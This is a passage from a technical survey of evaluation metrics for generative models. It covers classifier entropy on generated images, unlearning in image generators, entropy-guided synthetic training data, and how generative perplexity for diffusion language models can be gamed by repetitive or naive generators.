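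The method also makes the classifier less accurate. The classifier that produced these samples was right on only 45% of ImageNet images, compared with more than 75% for the Inception networks that Barratt and Sharma used. It is probably also less certain about good images, so an evaluator would have to remeasure the entropy of real images. According to Javid and colleagues, adversarially trained classifiers guide diffusion models only slightly better than ordinary ones.

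### How much optimisation the measure tolerates

Researchers rarely alter pixels to improve their score, and much more often use it to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep or which architecture to publish. Barratt and Sharma argue that these choices also lead, more slowly, to models whose output resembles adversarial examples. They expect the effect to become significant only if researchers go on selecting by the score for a long time. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by choosing checkpoints by entropy in some training runs and by human ratings in others.

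The closest evidence comes from selecting individual images. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, generated up to 256 candidates for each ImageNet image from different starting noise and kept the one that a classifier rated highest for the requested class. The classifiers used features from CLIP or DINO, not the Inception network. As the number of candidates grew, the Inception Score kept rising, but beyond a certain point the FID got worse. Precision kept improving while recall fell.

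Unlike the pixel experiments, this search made the images less varied but not less realistic. Every candidate was an ordinary sample from the diffusion model, so there was no static to choose, and precision, which measures realism, rose. Ma and colleagues call the loss of variety verifier hacking and attribute it to the classifier rating each image separately. They saw the same pattern in a search that repeatedly adjusted the starting noise. The largest adjustments gave the best Inception Score, but the FID began to rise after about 1,000 runs of the network.

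Choosing among models is a much weaker form of selection than choosing among individual images. Picking one of 256 candidates for each of 50,000 images amounts to 8 bits of selection per image, or 400,000 bits in total. Picking one of 100 checkpoints amounts to 6.6 bits for the whole set, far too little to tailor individual pixels. But a single choice can still affect every image if the candidates differ in a setting such as guidance or truncation, which trades variety for confidence. The diffusion models that Shao and colleagues tested produced images with lower entropy than real photographs and worse quality ratings. This is what one would expect from years of such choices, but equally from strong guidance that developers chose for other reasons.

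How much optimisation is tolerable depends mainly on what the optimiser can change. If it can change pixels freely, a hundred small steps make the measure worthless. If a diffusion model keeps the images natural, moderate guidance can improve them, but too much first reduces their variety. Choosing among a handful of finished models is probably safe if they use the same guidance and truncation settings. In all these cases, it makes sense to stop once the mean entropy reaches that of held-out real images, then measure the result's recall and test it with a classifier not used in the selection.

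## Studies in which high entropy is the desired result

Some researchers want a classifier to be uncertain about generated images. In machine unlearning, they try to make an altered generator produce something it should have forgotten, and treat the classifier's uncertainty as success. In research on synthetic training data, they generate images that are hard to classify, because a classifier can learn more from them. Broken images also tend to have high entropy, so both groups need another way to check whether they succeeded.

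### Making a generator forget a class

Machine unlearning removes a chosen part of what a trained model has learned. For an image generator, this could be a class of objects, an artist's style or a particular person's face. Developers may want this for privacy, copyright or safety, and it usually takes far less computation than retraining a large model without the unwanted images.

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, developed a method that doesn't need the original training data. Simply training a model to make images of the forgotten class less probable worked badly. A digit generator trained this way still drew zeros, and its other digits got much worse. Heng and Soh instead choose replacement images, with distribution $q$, and train the model to produce those whenever someone requests the forgotten class $c_f$. The training maximises

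$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log p(x\mid\theta,c_f)\big]-\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\big[\log p(x\mid\theta,c_r)\big]$$

The first term rewards the model for producing the replacements. The middle term holds each weight $\theta_i$ near its original value $\theta_i^*$, and holds it more tightly if the model's output depends heavily on that weight, which $F_i$ measures. In the last term, the model rehearses the remaining classes $c_r$ on images that it generated before the change. (Heng and Soh's models can't compute these log-probabilities exactly, so the training maximises a lower bound on them.)

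The experiments with ten-class datasets used uniform noise as the replacements, with every pixel value equally likely. Heng and Soh reasoned that such images contain no class information, so a classifier should spread its probability evenly. The forgotten class would then get 10%, and the prediction entropy would reach its maximum of 3.32 bits. They requested 500 images of the forgotten class from each altered model and scored them with a fixed classifier trained on real images from the same dataset. The table gives the averages, with entropies converted from nats to bits. STL-10 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 but at a higher resolution.

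| Dataset and forgotten class | Entropy before | Entropy after | Probability of forgotten class before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, "0" | 0.15 bits | 3.16 bits | 96.7% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, airplane | 0.04 bits | 2.12 bits | 97.9% | 15.6% |
| STL-10, airplane | 0.06 bits | 2.60 bits | 98.7% | 1.9% |

The digit generator, a variational autoencoder (a network that turns a short random code into an image), came within 0.16 bits of the maximum. The other two generators were diffusion models, and they stayed 1.20 and 0.72 bits below it. Heng and Soh report this shortfall without explaining it. Leftover airplanes can't be the whole reason. Let $\bar p$ be the average probability of the forgotten class. If the classifier had spread the rest of its probability evenly over the other nine classes, the mean entropy would have been at least

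$$(1-\bar p)\log_2 9$$

This comes to 2.68 bits for CIFAR-10 and 3.11 bits for STL-10, about half a bit more than the measured values. The classifier must therefore have favoured some of the other nine classes.

The classifier may be the cause rather than the generator. Ordinary classifiers often make confident predictions on noise, as the detection experiments showed, so even perfect noise might not reach 3.32 bits. The classifiers also differed, since a small two-layer network scored the digits and a ResNet-34 scored the photographs. Alternatively, the diffusion models' noise may have kept some faint structure. Scoring real uniform noise with the same classifiers would help separate these explanations and provide a better target than the theoretical maximum, but Heng and Soh don't report doing this.

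On CIFAR-10, they raised $\lambda$ from 10, the value in the table, to 50 and 100, which lowered the entropy from 2.12 bits to 1.69 and 1.54. They take this as a sign that some information about the forgotten class was leaking into the images. The class probabilities only partly support that reading. At $\lambda=50$, the entropy fell even though the probability of "airplane" also fell slightly, from 15.6% to 14.2%. That probability rose only at $\lambda=100$, to 23.5%.

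The entropy of the forgotten class also does not measure how well the model generates the other nine. A generator that produced noise for every class would pass the test, so Heng and Soh measured the remaining classes separately. On CIFAR-10, the FID of these classes improved slightly, from 9.67 to 9.08, while recall fell from 0.788 to 0.767. On STL-10, FID worsened from 14.5 to 18.0 and recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713. Without the rehearsal term, the FID on CIFAR-10 rose to 126.

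### What the generator draws instead

Near-maximal entropy rules out a recognisable zero but doesn't show what the generator produced instead. When prompted for a 0, the generator might produce static, a blend of several digits or a perfect letter K, and a digit classifier could be equally uncertain about all three. A classifier's predictions for good photographs can also have high entropy if its labels don't fit them.

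A generator can forget a class and still produce samples with low prediction entropy. If it draws a clear 7 whenever someone requests a 0, the entropy is close to zero, and so is the probability the classifier assigns to "0". That probability is therefore the more direct test of forgetting. High entropy is a sensible additional goal only if the replacement should be unrecognisable.

Heng and Soh wanted recognisable replacements when they applied their method, Selective Amnesia, to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They replaced Brad Pitt with an unnamed middle-aged man in one version and with a clown in another. In the first version, a celebrity detector's average probability for Pitt fell from 0.606 to 0.075 in images where it found a face. A competing method, SLD, scored even lower, at 0.005, but its faces tended to be distorted, which Heng and Soh suspect explains the low score.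 The detector found no face in 35% of the images from another method, ESD, compared with 6% for Selective Amnesia. A method can thus score well by spoiling the image, even when the score doesn't measure entropy.

In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) trained two auxiliary models, one on the images a generator should forget and one on images to keep, and used the difference between their predictions to steer the generator. They applied this method to a random half of the dog classes in ImageNet. They noted that a naive method could "unlearn" a class by producing noise, so they tested content and quality separately. One multimodal language model estimated the probability that each image showed the requested class, and another compared its visual quality with that of an image from the unaltered generator.

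The strongest settings cut the average probability of a forgotten class from 97% to 1%, but the judge preferred these images to the unaltered generator's only 31% of the time. Two milder settings both left the probability at 20%, but the judge preferred the images from one 38% of the time and those from the other only 20% of the time. These two settings would have scored the same on a test of class content alone.

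### Comparison with models that never saw the data

Another standard for unlearning is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) applied this standard to classifiers that had to forget some of their training images. They examined the altered classifier's own entropy on those images, rather than a fixed classifier's entropy on generated samples.

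One method the researchers tested gives the images random labels and continues training. Afterwards, the entropies for these images clustered around chance level, which looks like complete forgetting. A retrained classifier was less certain about the images than the original one, but its entropies did not cluster around chance level. Although it had not seen these images, a retrained classifier can still recognise most of them if other images of the same class remain in the training data. When the researchers removed 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class, the retrained classifier got only 19.3% of them wrong.

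An unnatural cluster at chance level can reveal which images someone tried to remove. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, because trying to hide something can draw attention to it. The network also relearned the images very quickly, which showed that the random labels had removed little information from the weights. Maximal uncertainty was therefore the wrong target, as zero entropy is for ordinary samples.

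A comparison for generators would need to show what a model that had never seen an airplane draws when asked for one. Heng and Soh trained generators on only the other nine classes, but they used them to judge the quality of images from those classes. They do not report the entropy of the images these generators produce when asked for an airplane.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison for artistic styles, using a benchmark with images in 50 styles and a classifier trained to recognise them. The usual score is the share of images requested in the forgotten style that the classifier does not assign to that style. Two unlearning methods, EDiff and ESD, scored 98% and 100%.

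The researchers then asked models that had never trained on Van Gogh's style for pictures in that style. Across different training runs, these models drew in a consistent but incorrect style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy patterns in the background. The two unlearning methods instead produced images with inconsistent or neutral styles.

To measure the difference without a classifier, Cho and colleagues compare the probabilities that the retrained model $p_r$ and the unlearned model $p_u$ give to each other's samples for the same prompt $c$:

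$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid c)}{p_u(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x\mid c)}{p_r(x\mid c)}\right]$$

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. For diffusion models, it is estimated from how well each model removes noise from the images, assuming that the error in the estimated log-probability is similar for both models. In experiments on text and images, methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual tests were still far from the retrained models, and many were further away than the original model was before unlearning.

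The 98% and 100% are classification rates, so they don't show that the entropy was high. With 50 styles, an image that gets 97% for some other style passes the test with an entropy of about 0.36 bits, while one with its probability spread almost evenly could also pass with an entropy close to the maximum of 5.64 bits. Both tests use only a classifier's output on the unlearned model's images, without comparing them to what a retrained model would draw, and the same would be true of a test based on entropy. The classifier might confidently take the brown and blue pictures for one of its other styles, or it might be uncertain about them. An evaluator would have to measure the entropy of those pictures to know the target entropy.

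However, the goal isn't always to match a retrained model. Merchant and Levy consider aggressive suppression reasonable for toxic content, but not for a financial model that should make decisions as if it knew nothing of the 2008 crisis. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, complain that researchers often leave the desired output undefined and use unreliable detectors. In their example, a model that has forgotten Van Gogh should treat a request for a Van Gogh-style picture of a man in a wheat field as if it had not mentioned the style, and produce an image of similar quality. By that standard, the entropy for the objects in the picture should stay about the same. Near-maximal entropy is appropriate only when the developer wants the model to output noise.

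### Generating images that a classifier finds difficult

Low entropy can be a fault in images meant for training. In *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023) added up to 100 steps of noise to real CIFAR-10 images and used a diffusion model to remove it. The more noise they added, the more of the final image came from the model. They then scored the results with a fixed classifier trained on real CIFAR-10 images.

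The mean prediction entropy fell as the images became more synthetic, while FID, precision and recall all got worse. Yamaguchi and Fukuda also trained new classifiers on the images. Accuracy on real test photographs was 89.52% after training on real images, 87.41% with images restored from 50 steps of noise, and 84.15% with fully synthetic ones. They conclude that the diffusion model pulls images towards typical examples of their class and leaves out the edges of the distribution. These images were easier to classify than real ones, which was part of what made them worse training data.

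Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, deliberately raised the entropy instead. They used a version of ImageNet in which the number of photographs per class ranges from 5 to 1,280. They first trained a classifier on these photographs and then had a diffusion model generate enough images to bring every class up to 1,300. The gradient that steers each image is

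$$\nabla\log p(x)+\gamma\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)+\omega\,\nabla H\big(p_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first two terms come from the diffusion model and keep the image natural and in the requested class $y$. The last term pushes the image towards higher entropy under the classifier $p_\phi$, the reverse of ordinary classifier guidance. The researchers then trained a new classifier on the real and generated images together. They compared entropy with two other kinds of feedback, the classifier's loss and a hardness score, which measures how far an image is from its class average in the classifier's features. Coverage in the table measures diversity.

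| Feedback from the classifier | FID | Coverage | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.63 | 0.722 | 60.16% | 54.79% |
| Loss | 18.48 | 0.639 | 62.19% | 54.78% |
| Hardness score | 10.84 | 0.820 | 57.7% | 56.57% |
| Entropy | 21.36 | 0.614 | 65.7% | 57.7% |

The images generated with entropy feedback had the worst FID and the lowest coverage, but the classifier trained on them was the most accurate. The classifier trained on the images with the best FID and coverage was the least accurate overall. Entropy feedback reached 64.7% accuracy on the test set, one percentage point more than an earlier method that used twice as many synthetic images. On a dataset of scenes, it beat that method by only 0.2 points, 42.8% to 42.6%.

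Entropy worked better than the loss, even though the loss directly measures how wrong the classifier is. This is probably because the two treat mislabelled images differently. If the classifier splits its probability equally between the requested class and one other, the loss and the entropy are both 1 bit. If the image then changes until the requested class gets only 1%, the loss rises to 6.64 bits but the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. Feedback from the loss therefore rewards turning a leopard into a clear picture of a jaguar that is still labelled "leopard", whereas feedback from entropy rewards changing the image only until the two classes are equally likely.

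### Deliberate Practice

In the 2023 method, the classifier gives feedback once, after training on real photographs. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, removed the need for real training images and let the feedback change as the classifier learns:

1. Generate an initial set of images and start training a classifier on them.
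2. When its accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving, generate more images, steering them towards high entropy under the current classifier.
3. Add these to the training set, continue training, and return to step 2 at the next plateau.

On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, a classifier trained on 128,000 images from this procedure was 62.7% accurate on real photographs. Training on 4 million images generated in advance, without entropy guidance, gave 62.3%. With all 1,000 classes, 640,000 images from the procedure gave 47.9%, compared with 45.6% for 13 million images generated in advance. Longer training and more images raised the 47.9% figure to 55.1%, still far below the 82.6% of a classifier trained on 1.3 million real photographs.

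The improvement comes from the entropy guidance rather than from adding images gradually. With the same final number of images from the 100 classes, accuracy was 61.6% without guidance ($\omega=0$), 66.7% at $\omega=0.03$, 68.0% at $\omega=0.05$ and 66.9% at $\omega=0.07$.

Unlike with a fixed classifier, an image's entropy in this method can change as the classifier trains. Early in training, high-entropy images of school buses often had unusual colours. Later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also looked at images that the classifier got wrong when they were added. Earlier versions of the classifier had made fewer mistakes on them, so an image can become harder as the classifier learns other things.

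### Keeping hard images apart from broken ones

A classifier's prediction can have high entropy both for a school bus seen from a strange angle, which can be a useful training example, and for a yellow smear labeled "school bus", which probably isn't. Neither method directly tests for this difference, and both rely mainly on the diffusion model to keep the images in their class.

The 2023 method adds a second safeguard because the diffusion model sometimes drew the wrong thing when prompted with only a class name. For "sorrel", it drew the plant, although the ImageNet class is a horse. A classifier with no class for the plant could well be uncertain about such a picture, but training on it would not help the classifier recognize horses. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues therefore also gave the diffusion model a summary of a random real photograph from the class. This improved FID from 18.46 to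 14.24 but made the images less varied, so they randomly deleted parts of the summary to restore some variety. They still had to balance $\gamma$ against $\omega$. In their examples of African chameleons, a large $\gamma$ gave typical, easy pictures, and a large $\omega$ gave unusual ones that might no longer show chameleons.

Deliberate Practice uses only the class name and a small $\omega$. Its main check is the classifier's accuracy on real photographs, which measures the quality of the whole set of images rather than of each one. As Ravuri and Vinyals noted, even a set that includes pure noise can train a good classifier.

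In a further experiment, selecting too strongly for entropy reduced accuracy. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained a classifier on 130,000 images, then added the 130,000 with the highest entropy from pools of up to 2.4 million. Accuracy improved as the pool grew, but fell again beyond a certain size. Stronger guidance had the same effect. The researchers think the most likely cause of the decline is harmful outliers among the high-entropy images.

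Their theory suggests that outliers may not be the only cause of the loss in accuracy. They analysed a linear classifier trained only on points close to a decision boundary. Keeping the harder points improved accuracy up to a limit, after which stricter selection reduced it. Every point in this model has the correct label and comes from the true distribution, so broken samples can't explain the loss. With generated images, accuracy could fall because the images are broken or because too few ordinary ones remain, and someone would have to look at the images to find out which.

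## The equivalent measure for generated text

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns each token a probability of coming next. A fixed language model can therefore score text that another model generated without a prompt, much as a fixed image classifier scores images generated unconditionally.

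The usual score is generative perplexity. Let $x=(x_1,\dots,x_L)$ be a generated text of $L$ tokens, $G$ the distribution it comes from, and $R$ the fixed language model, usually called the judge:

$$\mathrm{GenPPL}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\Big[-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log R(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big]\Big)$$

Each term $-\log R(x_i\mid\dots)$ is the surprise at one token. It is zero if the judge gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. A text would have a generative perplexity of 20 if the judge gave every token a probability of 1/20. Researchers usually treat lower values as better.

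### Surprise at a token and the entropy of a prediction

Generative perplexity is not the average entropy of the judge's predictions. An unconditional image has no label to check, but a text contains the very token that the judge was predicting, so an evaluator can look up that token's probability. The two measures can differ greatly, as a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, shows:

| Judge's prediction | Token in the text | Entropy of the prediction | Surprise at the token |
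|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for A, 0.01 for B | A | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 0.99 for A, 0.01 for B | B | 0.08 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 0.5 for each | A or B | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A text that keeps contradicting confident predictions has a low mean prediction entropy and a very high perplexity. The two averages agree if each token occurs as often as the judge predicts. In general, the average surprise is a cross-entropy, which has two parts:

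$$\log\mathrm{GenPPL}=\frac1L\Big[H(G)+\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R)\Big]$$

$H(G)$ is the entropy of the generator's distribution over whole texts, so it measures how varied the output is. Generative perplexity can therefore fall because the generator has become more like the judge or because its output has become less varied.

### Why diffusion language models need a judge

Most language models generate text one token at a time and can calculate the probability of any text, so researchers evaluate them by their perplexity on real text held out of training. Diffusion language models start from noise and revise many positions at once. Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, describe two common kinds of noise, which replace tokens with either a mask symbol or random tokens.

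The probability that such a model produces a given text is a sum over all the routes by which it could generate that text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, note that the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the text and the number of steps. Researchers can calculate bounds on the probability instead, but according to Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, the gap between the bound and the true value differs between kinds of model, which makes comparisons unreliable. Researchers can compute generative perplexity without this probability, using only samples and a judge model.

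The judge is usually GPT-2 Large. Many diffusion language models train on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit that imitates GPT-2's training data, so the text being scored is similar to the text the judge was trained on. Generative perplexity is prominent enough to appear in the abstract of *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling*, which reports that a new architecture scored 101.8 on a small computing budget, compared with 830.8 for a standard masked model. A graph in the paper gives an entropy in parentheses beside each perplexity.

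The entropy that accompanies generative perplexity is usually unigram entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its tokens. If $\hat p_x(v)$ is the share of token $v$ in text $x$, it is

$$H_{\mathrm{uni}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\Big[-\sum_v \hat p_x(v)\ln\hat p_x(v)\Big]$$

Unigram entropy ignores word order and doesn't involve the judge. Studies of text report it in nats. A text that repeats one token has an entropy of zero, and a text of 1,024 tokens, all different, has 6.93 nats. Researchers added the measure because repetitive text can get a low generative perplexity, since the judge can assign a high probability to a phrase that has already occurred a few times. Pynadath and colleagues measured an average of 5.43 nats on OpenWebText, with half of the texts between 5.37 and 5.55.

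They also showed that reporting both numbers is not enough to rank models. If the divergence from the judge stays the same while the generator's entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token, generative perplexity falls by 26%. Lowering the temperature of the generator's softmax is one way to reduce its entropy. They compared three diffusion models at three sets of temperatures and got contradictory rankings, although all the unigram entropies seemed reasonable. (They describe these as within about 0.3 nats of each other, but in one setting they range from 5.07 to 5.89.)

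Pynadath and colleagues recommend varying the temperature, plotting the two scores as a curve for each model, and comparing the models at equal unigram entropy. This assumes that unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as $H(G)$. *ConvergeFlow* (2026) also uses unigram entropy as a proxy for the entropy of whole sequences.

### Four entropies of generated text

Franca and Tong show why this assumption can fail by separating four entropies:

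- Pooled entropy, $H_{\mathrm{pool}}$, is the entropy of the token frequencies in all samples combined.
- Unigram entropy, $H_{\mathrm{uni}}$, uses the frequencies within each sample and averages the results.
- Position-wise entropy, $H_{\mathrm{pos}}$, measures how much the token at each position varies from sample to sample, averaged over the positions.
- Joint entropy, $H(G)$, is the entropy over whole texts. Dividing it by $L$ makes it comparable with the others.

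They are ordered as follows:

$$H_{\mathrm{uni}}\le H_{\mathrm{pool}},\qquad \frac{H(G)}{L}\le H_{\mathrm{pos}}\le H_{\mathrm{pool}}$$

Unigram and position-wise entropy have no fixed order. Three generators of two-token texts illustrate this, with values in bits:

| Generator | Pooled | Unigram | Position-wise | Joint, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A B" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "A A" or "B B", equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
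| Each token an independent coin toss | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The generator that always writes "A B" has the highest unigram entropy but no variety. Pynadath and colleagues defend unigram entropy as an approximation of the position-wise average, which is an upper limit on joint entropy per token. The approximation fails completely for this generator. Even the exact position-wise average would not be enough to rank the generators, because the other two have the same position-wise entropy but different joint entropies.

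Measuring joint entropy directly is infeasible. With about 50,000 possible tokens at each of 1,024 positions, almost every sample from an ordinary model is unique. A simple estimate from $N$ samples gives about $\log N$, whether the model can generate millions of distinct texts or vastly more.

### Good scores without a good model

No generator can get a lower generative perplexity than one that always outputs the judge's single most probable text. A generator that reproduced the judge's distribution exactly would score worse, because it would also write less probable texts. Franca and Tong then asked whether a generator could get a good score without learning any grammar. They built four from simple counts of tokens and phrases in the training data, with no training and no access to the judge:

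- Top-$k$ draws every token independently from the $k$ most common ones, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror-$k$ does the same for the first half of the text and then copies it.
- Periodic-$k$ lists the $k$ most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again at the end of the list.
- Phrase bank-$m$ joins randomly chosen five-token phrases from the $m$ most common.

The table compares them with real text and four trained diffusion models on OpenWebText. MAUVE uses a language model's features to compare a set of generated texts with real ones, and its best score is 1. Self-BLEU measures how much the samples overlap and is 1 if they are identical.

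| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 5.52 | 0.048 | 0.871 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
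| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 has the second-best generative perplexity and the highest unigram entropy (5.93 nats) of the generators tested. Its output is a meaningless list that begins with a comma, "the" and a full stop. Every run produces the same list, so its position-wise and joint entropies are both zero.

Franca and Tong attribute such scores to the match with common token frequencies, but repetition probably matters more. Over 60% of Periodic-400's 1,024 tokens repeat a list that the judge has already processed. A perplexity of 19.6 means about 3,050 nats of surprise over the whole text. If the repeats added no surprise, the first 400 tokens would average 7.6 nats each, a perplexity of about 2,000. The first pass could therefore be almost unpredictable and the text would still score well. Shorter lists, which repeat more often, had generative perplexities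 between 4.73 and 7.14, with unigram entropies in the same range as those of trained models. Top-64 also uses common tokens but doesn't repeat a fixed sequence, and it scored much worse.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, found the same weakness with well-written text. Real passages from OpenWebText had a generative perplexity of 15.14 and a unigram entropy of 5.443 nats. Replacing them with 512 copies of one passage gave a perplexity of 6.43 and an entropy of 5.735, so both measures improved even though every text was identical. When each text instead repeated its first half, all 512 texts were different, but perplexity fell to 4.63 and entropy fell only to 5.264.

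They also proved that, for texts of equal length, a generator that produces at most three texts can match any other on both scores. Each text can be plotted as a point, with its average surprise on one axis and its unigram entropy on the other. A generator's two scores depend only on the average of its points, and in a plane, some weighting of at most three of them always gives the same average. With more samples, one could estimate the average more precisely but still not tell whether it came from three texts or many.

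### Agreement with people

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* calls the metric "unsound" in an abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, but the later version of the paper contains evidence that partly supports the metric. Among the twelve trained generators, rankings by generative perplexity had a correlation of 0.90 with rankings based on Nemotron, a large language model that compared pairs of texts for quality. Including the four naive generators lowered the correlation to 0.46.

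Nine people also compared the 35-word openings of generated texts, giving 300 usable judgements. Nemotron's ranking of the trained generators had a correlation of 0.67 with theirs. Franca and Tong prefer Nemotron to generative perplexity for judging quality, but their published figures give generative perplexity a nearly equal correlation of 0.66 with the same human ratings. Most of the mismatch between generative perplexity and the human ratings came from CoBit-M, which had the best generative perplexity but ranked ninth of twelve with people. The comparison is rough because each generator appeared in fewer than 50 comparisons and a short opening can't show whether a text later repeats itself.

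A language model judge has the advantage of being harder to fool with gibberish. Nemotron, one of the four language models tested, ranked all four naive generators below every trained one. But another, MiniMax-M3, did not name a winner in 93% of comparisons, and its ratings placed Top-64 third.

Even where generative perplexity agrees with readability, it doesn't show whether a generator's output as a whole resembles real text. With more sampling steps, CoBit-M and ELF-B got better generative perplexities than real text, but their output moved further from real text on another measure. CoBit-M's samples became more alike, and ELF-B's became more repetitive. RePlaid, with a generative perplexity of 70.6, had the second-best average rank on six measures that compare whole collections of generated and real text.

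### Proposed replacements

Franca and Tong recommend several measures instead of a single score. For quality, they suggest having a capable language model rate the text, and reporting the ratings with unigram entropy to detect repetition within a text and position-wise entropy to detect identical samples. For resemblance to real text, they suggest MAUVE and several other distances computed from different text features, because the choice of features affected the rankings more than the choice of distance formula.

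One of these distances is new. Jeffreys coding divergence, or JCD, fits one text compressor to real text, with probabilities $q_P$, and another to generated text, with probabilities $q_G$. It then measures how many extra bits each needs for new text of the other kind:

$$\mathrm{JCD}=\frac12\left(\frac{\sum_{x\,\text{real}}\log_2\frac{q_P(x)}{q_G(x)}}{\text{bytes of real text}}+\frac{\sum_{x\,\text{generated}}\log_2\frac{q_G(x)}{q_P(x)}}{\text{bytes of generated text}}\right)$$

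The part computed on real text is large if the generator omits things found in real text, and the other part is large if it produces things that aren't. For ELF-M, another diffusion model, the two parts were 0.181 and 0.050 bits per byte respectively, which suggests realistic output that lacks variety. For Periodic-400, the part computed on real text was 5.94, compared with at most 0.48 for any trained model. However, the compressors use at most two and a half preceding bytes, so JCD can't detect an incoherent argument.

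For comparisons with older results, they suggest dividing generative perplexity by $\exp(H_{\mathrm{pos}})$. This removes the reward for producing the same text every time, but it gives Mirror a better adjusted score than any trained diffusion model in the study, because Mirror's copied half reduces its joint entropy without changing its position-wise entropy. Position-wise entropy also depends on the number of samples, as marginal entropy does for images. With 1,024 samples it can't exceed 6.93 nats, although the pooled entropy of real text is about 7.5 nats according to Jiang and colleagues' figures.

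Nobody seems to have published a reply directly defending generative perplexity. Jiang and colleagues independently propose a similar remedy, Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), which compares the features of real and generated texts in GPT-2 Large. KTD was close to 0 for two sets of real text, 0.246 for texts that repeated their own openings and 1.020 for copies of one passage. It can miss rare failures, because its ideal value is proportional to the square of their frequency. If 5% of a generator's texts are garbage and the rest are perfect, the ideal value is only 1/400 of what it would be if all of them were garbage.

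Franca and Tong's results also show how much generative perplexity depends on the set-up. They trained their own version of RePlaid with a different tokenizer, and it scored 17.09 with one sampler and 22.47 with another. The samples that RePlaid's developers gave them scored 70.6.

### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar data

Perplexity has a related problem when researchers use it to choose between models. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study how well a model's perplexity on correct answers reflects its accuracy. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$. The logarithm of its perplexity is

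$$-a\ln(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 80% of the time at 60% confidence has a perplexity of 1.81. One that is right 85% of the time at 99% confidence has a perplexity of 2.01, so the less accurate model has the better (lower) perplexity. The more accurate model has the lower prediction entropy, at 0.08 bits compared with 0.97.

Veličković and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a version every 100 steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, entropy fell as the network improved, and perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the lowest entropies but one of the worst perplexities.

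This experiment concerns model selection. It compares models on a fixed set of correct answers, whereas generative perplexity uses one fixed judge to compare texts. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 Large scores generated samples incorrectly, but it is a reason not to treat a judge's confidence on unfamiliar text as evidence that the judge is right.

They also prove that, for a common type of language model that can copy one arbitrarily long string of bits with certainty, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly even though its perplexity on them is close to the ideal value of 1. Averaging over many tokens hides the mistake, and it has the same effect in generative perplexity. One absurd token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats of surprise, but in a text of 1,024 tokens it raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

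### Text and images compared

Repetition is the typical low-entropy failure in text. When a passage repeats, the judge predicts the next tokens confidently and correctly, so both entropy and surprise fall. Image classifiers have a milder version of this problem, since repeating a feature sometimes raised their confidence in images optimised to fool them.

Generative perplexity is more sensitive to arrangement than many image classifiers, which often still recognise a photograph cut into nine pieces and shuffled. When Jiang and colleagues reordered four blocks within short real texts, generative perplexity nearly doubled, from 26.0 to 49.6, while MAUVE hardly changed. But generative perplexity can still favour incoherent text. They also joined unrelated passages of about 256 tokens, chosen for their low perplexity under the judge model. The joined texts scored 11.51, better than the 15.14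 of ordinary real texts of the same length, although one jumped from Android development to professional football.

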